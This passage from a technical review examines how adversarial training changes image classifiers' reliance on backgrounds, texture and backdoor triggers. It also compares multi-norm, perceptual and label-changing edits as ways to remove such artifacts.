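### Tests on new backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s, to find out whether image classifiers behave like the linear model. For each architecture, five networks were trained with L2 perturbations, at radii from 0.25 to 5, and five with L∞ perturbations, at radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. An ordinarily trained network of each architecture served as the baseline.

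The first test used ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One version of its test set pastes each object onto the background of another picture of the same class, and a second version uses the background of a random picture. The "background gap" is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both contain pasted objects, so cutting and pasting alone does not explain the gap.

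The second test used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of birds on land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds are on land and water birds on water. Half of the test pictures reverse this pairing, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

| Test | L2-trained networks with a larger gap than the baseline | L∞-trained networks with a larger gap than the baseline |
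|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The L2 results are consistent, while the L∞ results are split almost evenly. The effect could also be large. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 5 by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Part of this difference may arise because the robust networks are worse at recognizing objects in general, which alone might make them depend more on backgrounds. The robust ResNet-50 classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, against 75.8% for its baseline. None of the ordinary networks in the study was as inaccurate as the most robust ones.

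In the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final linear layer on the bird pictures, without attacks, to preserve the robustness of the earlier layers. The result is therefore also limited to features that the networks had learned from ImageNet. Adversarial training on Waterbirds itself could have a different effect.

They also measured reliance on the background by adding noise to either the object or its surroundings and comparing how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset with outlines of the objects, robust networks trained under either norm were less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, this was true only of L2 training. The team suggests that with 1,000 classes, a smaller perturbation can make a background resemble that of a wrong class. The artifacts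 would then have a smaller scale, for which the linear model predicts no effect under L∞. They did not measure the scale of the backgrounds, so this explanation is a conjecture.

ObjectNet consists of real photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Robust networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on these photographs than ordinary networks did. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to whole pictures, the fraction was about the same for both, so robust networks do not lose more accuracy on every kind of unfamiliar picture. But ObjectNet changes the object's orientation as well as its background, and an unusual angle can hide the shape by which a network recognizes a chair, so the larger relative drop on ObjectNet cannot be attributed to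 backgrounds alone.

### How an artifact can raise robust accuracy

A network that relies on an artifact the attack cannot change can have higher robust accuracy than its ability to recognize the objects would justify. Moayeri and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by adding 0.25 to every value in one color channel of each picture. They made most pictures from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and gave the rest the opposite shift. In the strongest version, the color matched the class group in 95% of pictures.

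A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the usual L∞ radius of 8/255. It affects 1,024 values, so its L2 norm can reach 8, sixteen times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. An attack within either ball can barely weaken the color cue.

They trained ResNet-18s on these pictures in the ordinary way, then attacked the networks on test pictures with the same color pattern. Accuracy rose with the correlation between color and class, both with and without an attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. Making pictures brighter or darker instead of changing their color had a similar effect.

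The result also appeared with more realistic artifacts. The team fine-tuned robust networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with backgrounds taken either from the object's own class or at random, then tested each network on the same kind of picture. In nearly all cases, the informative same-class backgrounds raised accuracy under attack more than they raised clean accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues found that non-robust features make networks vulnerable, which happens because those features are small enough for an attack to reverse. Relying on an artifact too large to reverse makes a network less vulnerable, as long as the test pictures contain the artifact too. We therefore cannot tell from robust accuracy, measured on pictures from the same source as the training set, whether a network has learned the object or its surroundings.

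### When L∞ training reduces reliance on an artifact

Some of the L∞-trained networks had smaller background gaps than their baselines, which the linear model does not explain. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for conditions under which L∞ perturbations reduce reliance on an artifact. Their artificial data had a core feature and an artifact, each made up of two overlapping, normally distributed clusters. The core feature's cluster always matches the label, while the artifact's cluster matches it with probability ζ. Each feature has a number m that measures how easily a classifier can separate its two clusters. For a one-dimensional feature with mean ±μ and standard deviation σ, m is μ²/σ².

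Adversarial training is hard to analyze because the weights and the perturbations change together. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb each training example once, using this classifier's gradient.
3. Train a second linear classifier on the perturbed data.
4. Compare both classifiers on clean test data in which the artifact matches the label half the time.

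If the second classifier is more accurate than the first, the perturbations have reduced the harm done by the artifact. Under L2, the analysis found no consistent region of improvement. Under L∞, accuracy improved for many combinations of features when the artifact's correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, accuracy improved if the core feature was easier to separate than the artifact and fell if the core feature was harder to separate.

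A calculation suggests why the norm matters. Suppose the core feature has a mean of 1 in the positive class, and the artifact has a mean of 1 in 70% of that class and −1 in the rest, so the artifact's average is 0.4. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers the core feature's average from 1 to 0.9 and the artifact's from 0.4 to 0.3. The artifact loses 25% of its signal and the core feature only 10%, so the second classifier should rely less on the artifact. If the artifact instead has means of 2 and −2 and matches the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.8. It then loses less than 6% of its signal, which is less than the core feature loses, so the perturbation favors the artifact. An L2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it has little effect on an artifact that the first classifier uses only slightly.

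The experiments used only linear classifiers and synthetic data with two features. On these data, adversarial training with a new perturbation at every step gave results similar to the proxy's. This supports the simplification, but it is not evidence that the simplification extends to deep networks and photographs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can yet use their conditions to predict what L∞ training will do to a particular background.

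Their results also partly agree with those of Moayeri and colleagues. Both analyses find that L∞ training can increase reliance on an artifact that is strong compared with the core feature, but they vary different properties of the feature. Multiplying a feature by three, as in the earlier linear model, makes it harder to perturb but does not help it separate the classes, because its noise grows too. In the 2026 analysis, the mean grows while the noise stays fixed, so the feature becomes harder to perturb and also separates the classes better. That analysis therefore cannot show which change matters more.

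### Texture and shape

Unlike backgrounds, some texture is faint enough for a small perturbation to change. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the standard test, which uses pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. People classify a cat's shape with an elephant's skin as a cat, but ordinary networks tend to classify it as an elephant. Shape determines the true label in these pictures, so texture acts as an artifact.

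Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training reduces this reliance. They changed the textures of test pictures by giving them the style of other images, while keeping the overall shapes. They counted only pictures that a network had classified correctly before the change. The test also included an undertrained ordinary network, whose clean accuracy was closer to that of the robust networks:

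| Training of a ResNet-18 | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, new texture | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, new texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| L∞, largest radius | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |
| L2, smallest radius | 74.1% | 22.5% | 64.2% | 21.1% |

The undertrained network did no better than the fully trained one on the new textures, so low clean accuracy does not explain the robust networks' advantage. But even the robust networks misclassified roughly four in five of the altered pictures.

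Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used the pictures with conflicting cues to test an AlexNet, a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3. Among answers that matched either cue, an average of 67% matched the shape, compared with 25% for ordinary networks.

Chen and colleagues also removed one cue at a time from pictures that both the ordinary and the robust version of a network had classified correctly. When they reduced the pictures to pure black and white, which removes most texture, the ordinary ResNet-50 was 17% accurate and the robust one 54%. When they cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape, the ordinary network did better, with 58% against 34%. The robust networks' first layers had smoother filters, which let less pixel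 noise through. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks discard fine, low-contrast detail.

A newer test casts doubt on the preference for shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many pictures with conflicting cues are hard to recognize. When 88 people labeled a sample of these pictures, their agreement about the texture was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard score is also a ratio, so it can rise because a network gets worse at recognizing texture. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%.

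One study built a set of 6,000 pictures, each showing either a clear shape or a clear texture, and recorded how high each network ranked the correct class among all its answers. On an older set of pictures, 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s had a significantly stronger preference for shape than an ordinary network. On the new set, the difference was not significant (p = 0.489), and the adversarially trained networks were not better at using either cue.

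This result weakens the claim that adversarial training teaches networks to use shape, but does not refute it, because a non-significant result can miss a real effect and the new set tests shape and texture on different classes of object. Kim and colleagues also expected adversarial training to have no effect, and treated the fact that the result matched as support for their test. The loss of texture is better established, because the shuffled pictures show it without relying on a ratio.

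Relying more on shape would not necessarily make a network better overall. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s and found that those with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Among the adversarially trained networks, those that used shape and texture about equally did best under attack and on sketches and other artistic versions of objects. These trends did not differ notably between L2 and L∞ training, whereas the results of the tests on backgrounds did.

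### Backdoor triggers

An attacker can also plant an artifact too large for the ball. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images of a target class, and later adds it to other images so that the model assigns them to that class.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small patch in the corner of 5% of the training images. They left the labels unchanged, so every image with a patch still had its correct label. The patch measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. The table gives the share of test images with the patch that the network assigned to the target class:

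| Dataset | L∞ training radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |

As with Wu and colleagues' pixel, the attack used in training probably makes many other cues unreliable but leaves the patch almost intact. Even a one-pixel trigger's success rate rose on CIFAR-10, from 31.1% to 69.8%.

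Weng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of robustness. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) preferred a narrower interpretation, that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently accompany a class. If so, the outcome should depend on the trigger, and later experiments support that.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the trigger and the training radius. One trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. L∞ training at 4/255 reduced this to 4.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.2%. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues give the blend as 10%, which changes each value by at most 0.1, or about 25/255. Perturbations of at most 4/255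 cannot erase such a picture, but they apparently weakened it enough to make other cues more useful. Random noise was much less effective, leaving a success rate of 31% at a similar clean accuracy.

For a checkerboard patch of 3 × 3 pixels, the results of Gao and colleagues agreed with those of Weng and colleagues up to an L∞ radius of 12/255. The success rate rose with the radius and reached 100% at 12/255. At 16/255 it fell to almost zero, and clean accuracy dropped to about 70%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because it did not cover the effect of larger radii.

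The size of the ball does not explain this sudden fall. A perturbation of 16/255 leaves about 87% of the contrast between black and white squares, so the patch remains easy to see. The result may depend on the small number of images the attacker had marked, which was 250, or 0.5% of the training set. Gao and colleagues do not identify the cause. They removed the patch with less loss of clean accuracy by training on images in which the adversarial attack moves pixels instead of changing their values. This reduced the patch's success rate to 3% with a clean accuracy of 84%, but it did not work against the blended picture.

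*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* and similar summaries can give the impression of a general conflict.

The 2024 paper summarizes five earlier studies as showing that networks made robust to certain adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable to backdoor attacks". The qualifier "certain" is needed because L∞ training at the usual radii strengthened small patches but removed the faint picture. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports that adversarial training adapted to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples, defended networks against several such attacks.

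A trigger that survives adversarial training can still be removed afterward. Weng and colleagues applied an existing defense that reconstructs the likely trigger from the trained network, adds it to images of every class and trains the network further on them, so that the trigger no longer predicts any one class. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a patch trigger in the adversarially trained network from 99.9% to 0%. The defense doesn't need a norm ball, but it only works on triggers that can be reconstructed and pasted onto other images.

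## Other perturbation sets and edits that change the label

Adversarial training with a norm ball applies one limit to the whole image, measures changes by pixel values and always keeps the original label. Relaxing one of these restrictions can let perturbations remove larger artifacts, but unlike using a norm ball, it usually requires knowledge about the artifact or the object.

### A ball that covers only part of the image

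Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset of images with an MNIST digit on top and a CIFAR-10 picture below. One class pairs the digit 0 with a picture of an automobile, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a picture of a truck. A GoogLeNet trained only on the CIFAR-10 pictures told the two classes apart with 95.4% accuracy.

Four standard architectures used only the digit in the joined images. Shah and colleagues showed this by replacing either the picture or the digit in each test image with a random one, so that it no longer matched the label. Replacing the picture had no effect on the networks' performance, while replacing the digit reduced it to chance. The team attributes this to "simplicity bias", a tendency of ordinary training to use the feature that needs the simplest decision boundary and ignore the rest.

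They then tried adversarial training with an L∞ radius of 0.3 over the whole image. Accuracy under attack rose from about 0% to more than 98%, but accuracy with random digits stayed at about 50%. The size of the radius probably explains the failure. At 0.3, the strokes keep enough contrast for a 0 and a 1 to remain easy to tell apart, but the CIFAR-10 pictures become very unreliable because the radius is almost ten times the usual one for that dataset. The training therefore favored using the digit even more strongly.

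Tao and colleagues succeeded by changing the shape of the ball. They allowed changes of up to 1 in the digit and none in the picture:

‖δ_digit‖∞ ≤ 1 and δ_picture = 0.

A change of 1 can turn a black pixel white, so the attack can erase the digit or draw the other one. The ranges below cover a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary joined images | Accuracy with random digits |
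|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9–100% | 48.8–49.1% |
| L∞ 0.3 on the whole image | 99.9–100% | 49.2–51.6% |
| Up to 1 on the digit only | 89.7–91.5% | 88.6–91.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary joined images fell by 8 to 10 points because the networks stopped using the digit, which predicts the label perfectly in this test set. The drop does not mean they became worse at recognizing vehicles.

Restricting the perturbation to the digit also removes the upper limit on the radius, because no change to the digit affects which vehicle the picture shows. The attack can therefore use the full pixel range without making the label wrong. Tao and colleagues' theorem about shifted training images holds for any measure of distance, so it covers this ball too.

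But someone has to decide that the digit is the artifact. The data are not enough to determine this, since both halves predict the label and Shah and colleagues' ideal classifier would use both. Someone also has to know where the artifact is. One mask might be enough for a source tag that always appears in the same corner, but masking a background requires an outline of the object in every picture. No mask would help with a color cast that covers the object as well.

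Adversarial training can fail even when the perturbation ball is the right size. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, each example had ten simple features and ten complex ones, and the complex ones separated the classes by a wider margin. A classifier using only the simple features could withstand L2 perturbations of up to 0.30, and one using all twenty could withstand up to 0.62. At radii up to 0.25, adversarial training produced perfectly robust networks that did not use the complex features. From 0.30 upwards, where robustness requires the complex features, the trained networks did no better than guessing. Tao and colleagues' networks had an easier task, because the attack left the pictures untouched.

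### Training on several norm balls

When nobody knows where the artifact is, training on several norms can at least widen the range of artifacts that the attack can erase. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ ball can erase a faint pattern but not a single bright pixel. The usual L1 ball can erase the pixel but not the pattern, so training on both could remove either artifact.

There are several ways to combine the attacks:

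- Random: draw one norm for each batch and attack within its ball. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) does this with Auto-PGD, combining L∞ and L1.
- Average: run every attack on each image and minimize the average of the resulting losses.
- Maximum: run every attack and train only on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD): at each step of a single attack, try the best step for each norm and keep the one that raises the loss most.

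The random method takes about as much compute as training on one norm. The average and maximum methods multiply that compute by the number of attacks.

The usual score is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. As *S2O* (2026) points out, it cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging norm. *Generalist++* (2025) instead defines union robustness as the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, so a network with 60% L∞ accuracy and 40% L2 accuracy would score 50%, although its union accuracy is at most 40%. Scores also depend on the radii. *S2O* tests an L1 radius of 12 with either 2/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, or 8/255 for L∞ and 1.5 for L2.

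Testing several norms exposes weaknesses that an L∞ test misses. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than under L∞ alone. L∞-trained networks were consistently weakest against L1 perturbations.

Training on several norms helps, but union accuracy remains low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and a router that sets how they are used for each image. It reached a union accuracy of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

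Perturbations from a union of balls can also fail to remove two artifacts that occur together. Suppose every training image carries both a faint pattern and a single bright pixel, each of which reveals its class. An L∞ perturbation can erase the pattern and an L1 perturbation can erase the pixel, but no perturbation in either ball erases both. A network that relies on both cues can therefore still classify every perturbed image without using the object. Erasing both would require the attack to apply one perturbation on top of the other, which also allows more change to the object.

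### Moving pixels and changing colors

Some attacks do not limit the change in pixel values. A spatial attack moves pixels by small, smoothly varying distances, and the resulting changes in pixel values often lie far outside the usual norm balls. A recoloring attack changes similar colors in similar ways.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with such attacks, with norm balls and with combinations of both. They tested the networks with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, L2 perturbations of up to 1, a spatial attack and a recoloring attack. The last two rows show perceptual training, their own method:

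| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recoloring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| All four, random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| All four, average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, maximum | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
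| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Training on spatial changes gave almost no protection against L∞ or L2 perturbations, and training on either norm gave little protection against spatial changes. The random method took little compute but was the least effective way to combine attacks, with a union accuracy below 1%.

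Training a network against one kind of attack may reduce the robustness it already has to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examined 21 attacks, starting from an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

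### A learned measure of visual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues' own method replaces the norm on pixel values with LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's internal responses to two images:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Here φ(x) contains the responses in all the layers, rescaled so that strong responses and large layers do not dominate. φ can come from the classifier being trained or from a separate network, such as AlexNet.

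To check that this distance matches what people see, the team showed crowd workers a photograph and a perturbed version for one second each, separated by a short blank, and asked whether the two were the same or different. Across about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks, the share of "different" answers rose with the AlexNet distance (correlation 0.94). Even an untrained network's features matched people's answers better than the L2 norm did.

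Attacking within this distance is harder than PGD, because there is no simple formula for the best step or for the projection. The attack used in training therefore raises

margin loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε),

where the penalty applies only outside the permitted distance, and λ grows from 1 to 10 during the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues omit the final projection to save time, so some training images end up slightly outside the ball.

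The perceptual attack takes a moderate amount of compute. Ten steps take 21 forward and 11 backward passes if the classifier supplies the features, or 31 and 21 if a separate network does, compared with ten of each for ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training took a quarter of the time of the average and maximum methods and had a slightly higher union accuracy, although it used none of the four test attacks in training. On ImageNet-100, the best version had a union accuracy of 32.5% over five attacks, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network.

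The networks are far from robust within the perceptual ball itself. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the ball to contain changes that people barely notice, which is its main limitation for artifacts. Erasing a legible source tag or replacing a background is easy to notice, so a ball that matches human perception well should exclude both. The team itself places patches outside the ball, since a patch can be plainly visible without changing the class. A larger radius would admit these changes, but it would also admit equally visible changes to the object. Avoiding this would require a distance that always separated harmless changes from label changes, which would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

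Measuring distance with the classifier's own features may add another problem. If the classifier responds strongly to a tag, erasing the tag changes those features a great deal, so the ball could exclude the perturbation most needed in training. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this case.

### Swapping backgrounds

When people know what the artifact is, they can edit it directly, without limiting the size of the change. If the artifact is the background, for example, they can paste each object onto another picture's background, as in the test pictures of ImageNet-9, to make training pictures in which the background carries no information about the class.

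The number of pictures that need editing depends on how the editor chooses the new backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. If the editor gives half of the pictures a land or water background at random, the share that match falls only to 72.5%. The editor has to give every picture a random background to reach 50%. Moving birds from matching to opposite backgrounds reaches 50% after changing only 45% of the pictures. The editor can also reach 50% by keeping all the originals and adding one copy of each with the opposite background.

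Such an edit is far larger than the perturbations in the usual norm balls, but it leaves the bird unchanged, so the label stays correct. The main difficulty is getting an accurate outline of every object. A poor outline can remove part of the object or include some of the old background. If the editor pastes objects from only some classes, the seams could become a new artifact.

### Adding a known artifact to other classes

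An editor can also leave the artifact where it is and add it to other classes. Anders and colleagues call this augmentative class artifact compensation. They prefer adding an artifact to removing it because an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels underneath. If z is a picture of the watermark and α is its opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1, the edited image is

x′ = (1 − α)x + αz.

Training then continues on a mixture of edited and unedited images with their original labels.

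The artifact should end up equally common in every class. Suppose there are equally many horse and car pictures, and 20% of the horse pictures carry a tag. Adding the tag to 20% of the car pictures makes it uninformative. Adding it to 50% would overcorrect, since only 29% of the tagged pictures would then show horses.

Anders and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, using networks trained on data in which 20% of one digit's images had a distinctive color. All the networks were about 99% accurate on similar test images. When every test image was colored, some fell to about 10% because they assigned all the images to the same class. After further training with 20% of every class colored, all the networks were almost as accurate on fully colored test sets as on ordinary ones.

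Results on ImageNet were mixed. The team fine-tuned a VGG-16 on 100 classes and gave a comparison network the same extra training without added artifacts. They then put each artifact on every validation image. The method clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons and with the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles. With the jigsaw pattern added, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the edited training kept accuracy at about 50%. The method made little difference for a watermark on garbage trucks, but neither network depended on the watermark much. Accuracy on the original validation images did not visibly drop.

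Some artifacts are hard to paste into a picture, such as the mannequin heads that often appear above stoles. For these, Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate images with the artifact from images without it, then add the resulting direction to the network's internal responses. This worked best at the input for simple patterns and at a deep layer for the mannequin head. The method depends on finding the right direction, and for one colored pattern on ocarinas, heatmaps showed that the network still relied on parts of the artifact.

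### Edits that change the label

All the methods so far keep the original label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) analyzes edits that can change it. The paper is about text, where an artifact might be the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

They treat each feature as present or absent and each label as 0 or 1. In unbiased data, a feature such as "amazing" appears equally often with both labels. To model bias, they suppose that whoever collects the data rejects an example with probability r if it has the feature and label 0. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share with label 1 is

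1/(2 − r).

The share is 50% when r is 0 and 75% when r is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back to 50%.

Someone then edits randomly chosen examples and labels the results afresh. Two quantities describe the edits, both measured among edited examples that have the feature:

- e is the share in which the edit added the feature.
- s is the share in which the edit changed the label.

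If the features, the edits and the label changes are all independent of each other, the share with label 1 becomes

(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r).

Setting this to one half and simplifying gives r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) = 0. A biased feature therefore becomes unbiased only if e = 1 or s = 1/2. For a feature that starts at 75%, the formula gives:

| Share of edits that flip the feature (e) | Label never changes | Label changes half the time | Label always changes |
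|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always flipping the feature works because examples without the feature are unbiased in this model, so adding it to them produces unbiased examples. Changing the label half the time works because it makes any mixture of two labels even.

Gardner and colleagues call their independence assumptions very strong and do not expect people's edits to satisfy them. Editing can introduce a new bias, for example, if the editor tends to change the label whenever a certain word changes. They recommend using the result as a guide and suggest monitoring the edited data for biased features. The share of a feature's examples that have a given label varies less by chance when the feature is more common. At three standard errors, that share must exceed 65% to stand out for a feature that occurs 100 times, but only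 51.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times.

They compared the theory with existing edits of two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an s of 0.43, and almost no words in the edited questions had a detectable bias. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews showed about as much bias as the originals. These results fit the formula, although two datasets are not a strong test of it.

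### What this suggests for norm-ball training

The comparison with images is only an analogy, because pixel values are not simply present or absent, and an attack chooses its changes according to the current classifier, so those changes depend on the features. But norm-ball training never changes the label, which corresponds to s = 0 and the first column of percentages in the table. In that case, only e = 1 removes the bias, which means the attack must be able to alter the artifact so thoroughly that its original state no longer matters. If the ball is too small for that, part of the link between artifact and label remains.

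An oversized perturbation ball makes core features uninformative too. An edit that changes the label can avoid this. Suppose an editor turns a horse into a car, leaves the source tag in place and changes the label to "car". The object's shape still predicts the label, but the tag now appears with both labels. Say 75% of the original tagged pictures show horses and the rest show cars. If the editor adds one edited copy of each picture, turning horses into cars and cars into horses, exactly 50% of the combined tagged pictures show horses.

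Tramèr and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues have already made some perturbations that change what people see in this way. Training a classifier on such images, with the labels that people gave them, would teach it which changes matter. But people would have to check the labels, an expense that the norm bound was meant to avoid, and they would probably disagree about many of the images, as Wei and colleagues' participants did.

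Image generators could make both kinds of edit easier, by changing the background while keeping the animal or the animal while keeping the background. But a generator that imitates a biased collection will probably reproduce its artifacts, and, as with Gardner and colleagues' biased sampling, producing more images from the same source would not remove the bias. The editor still has to specify what should change and what should stay, and then make sure that the label fits the result.
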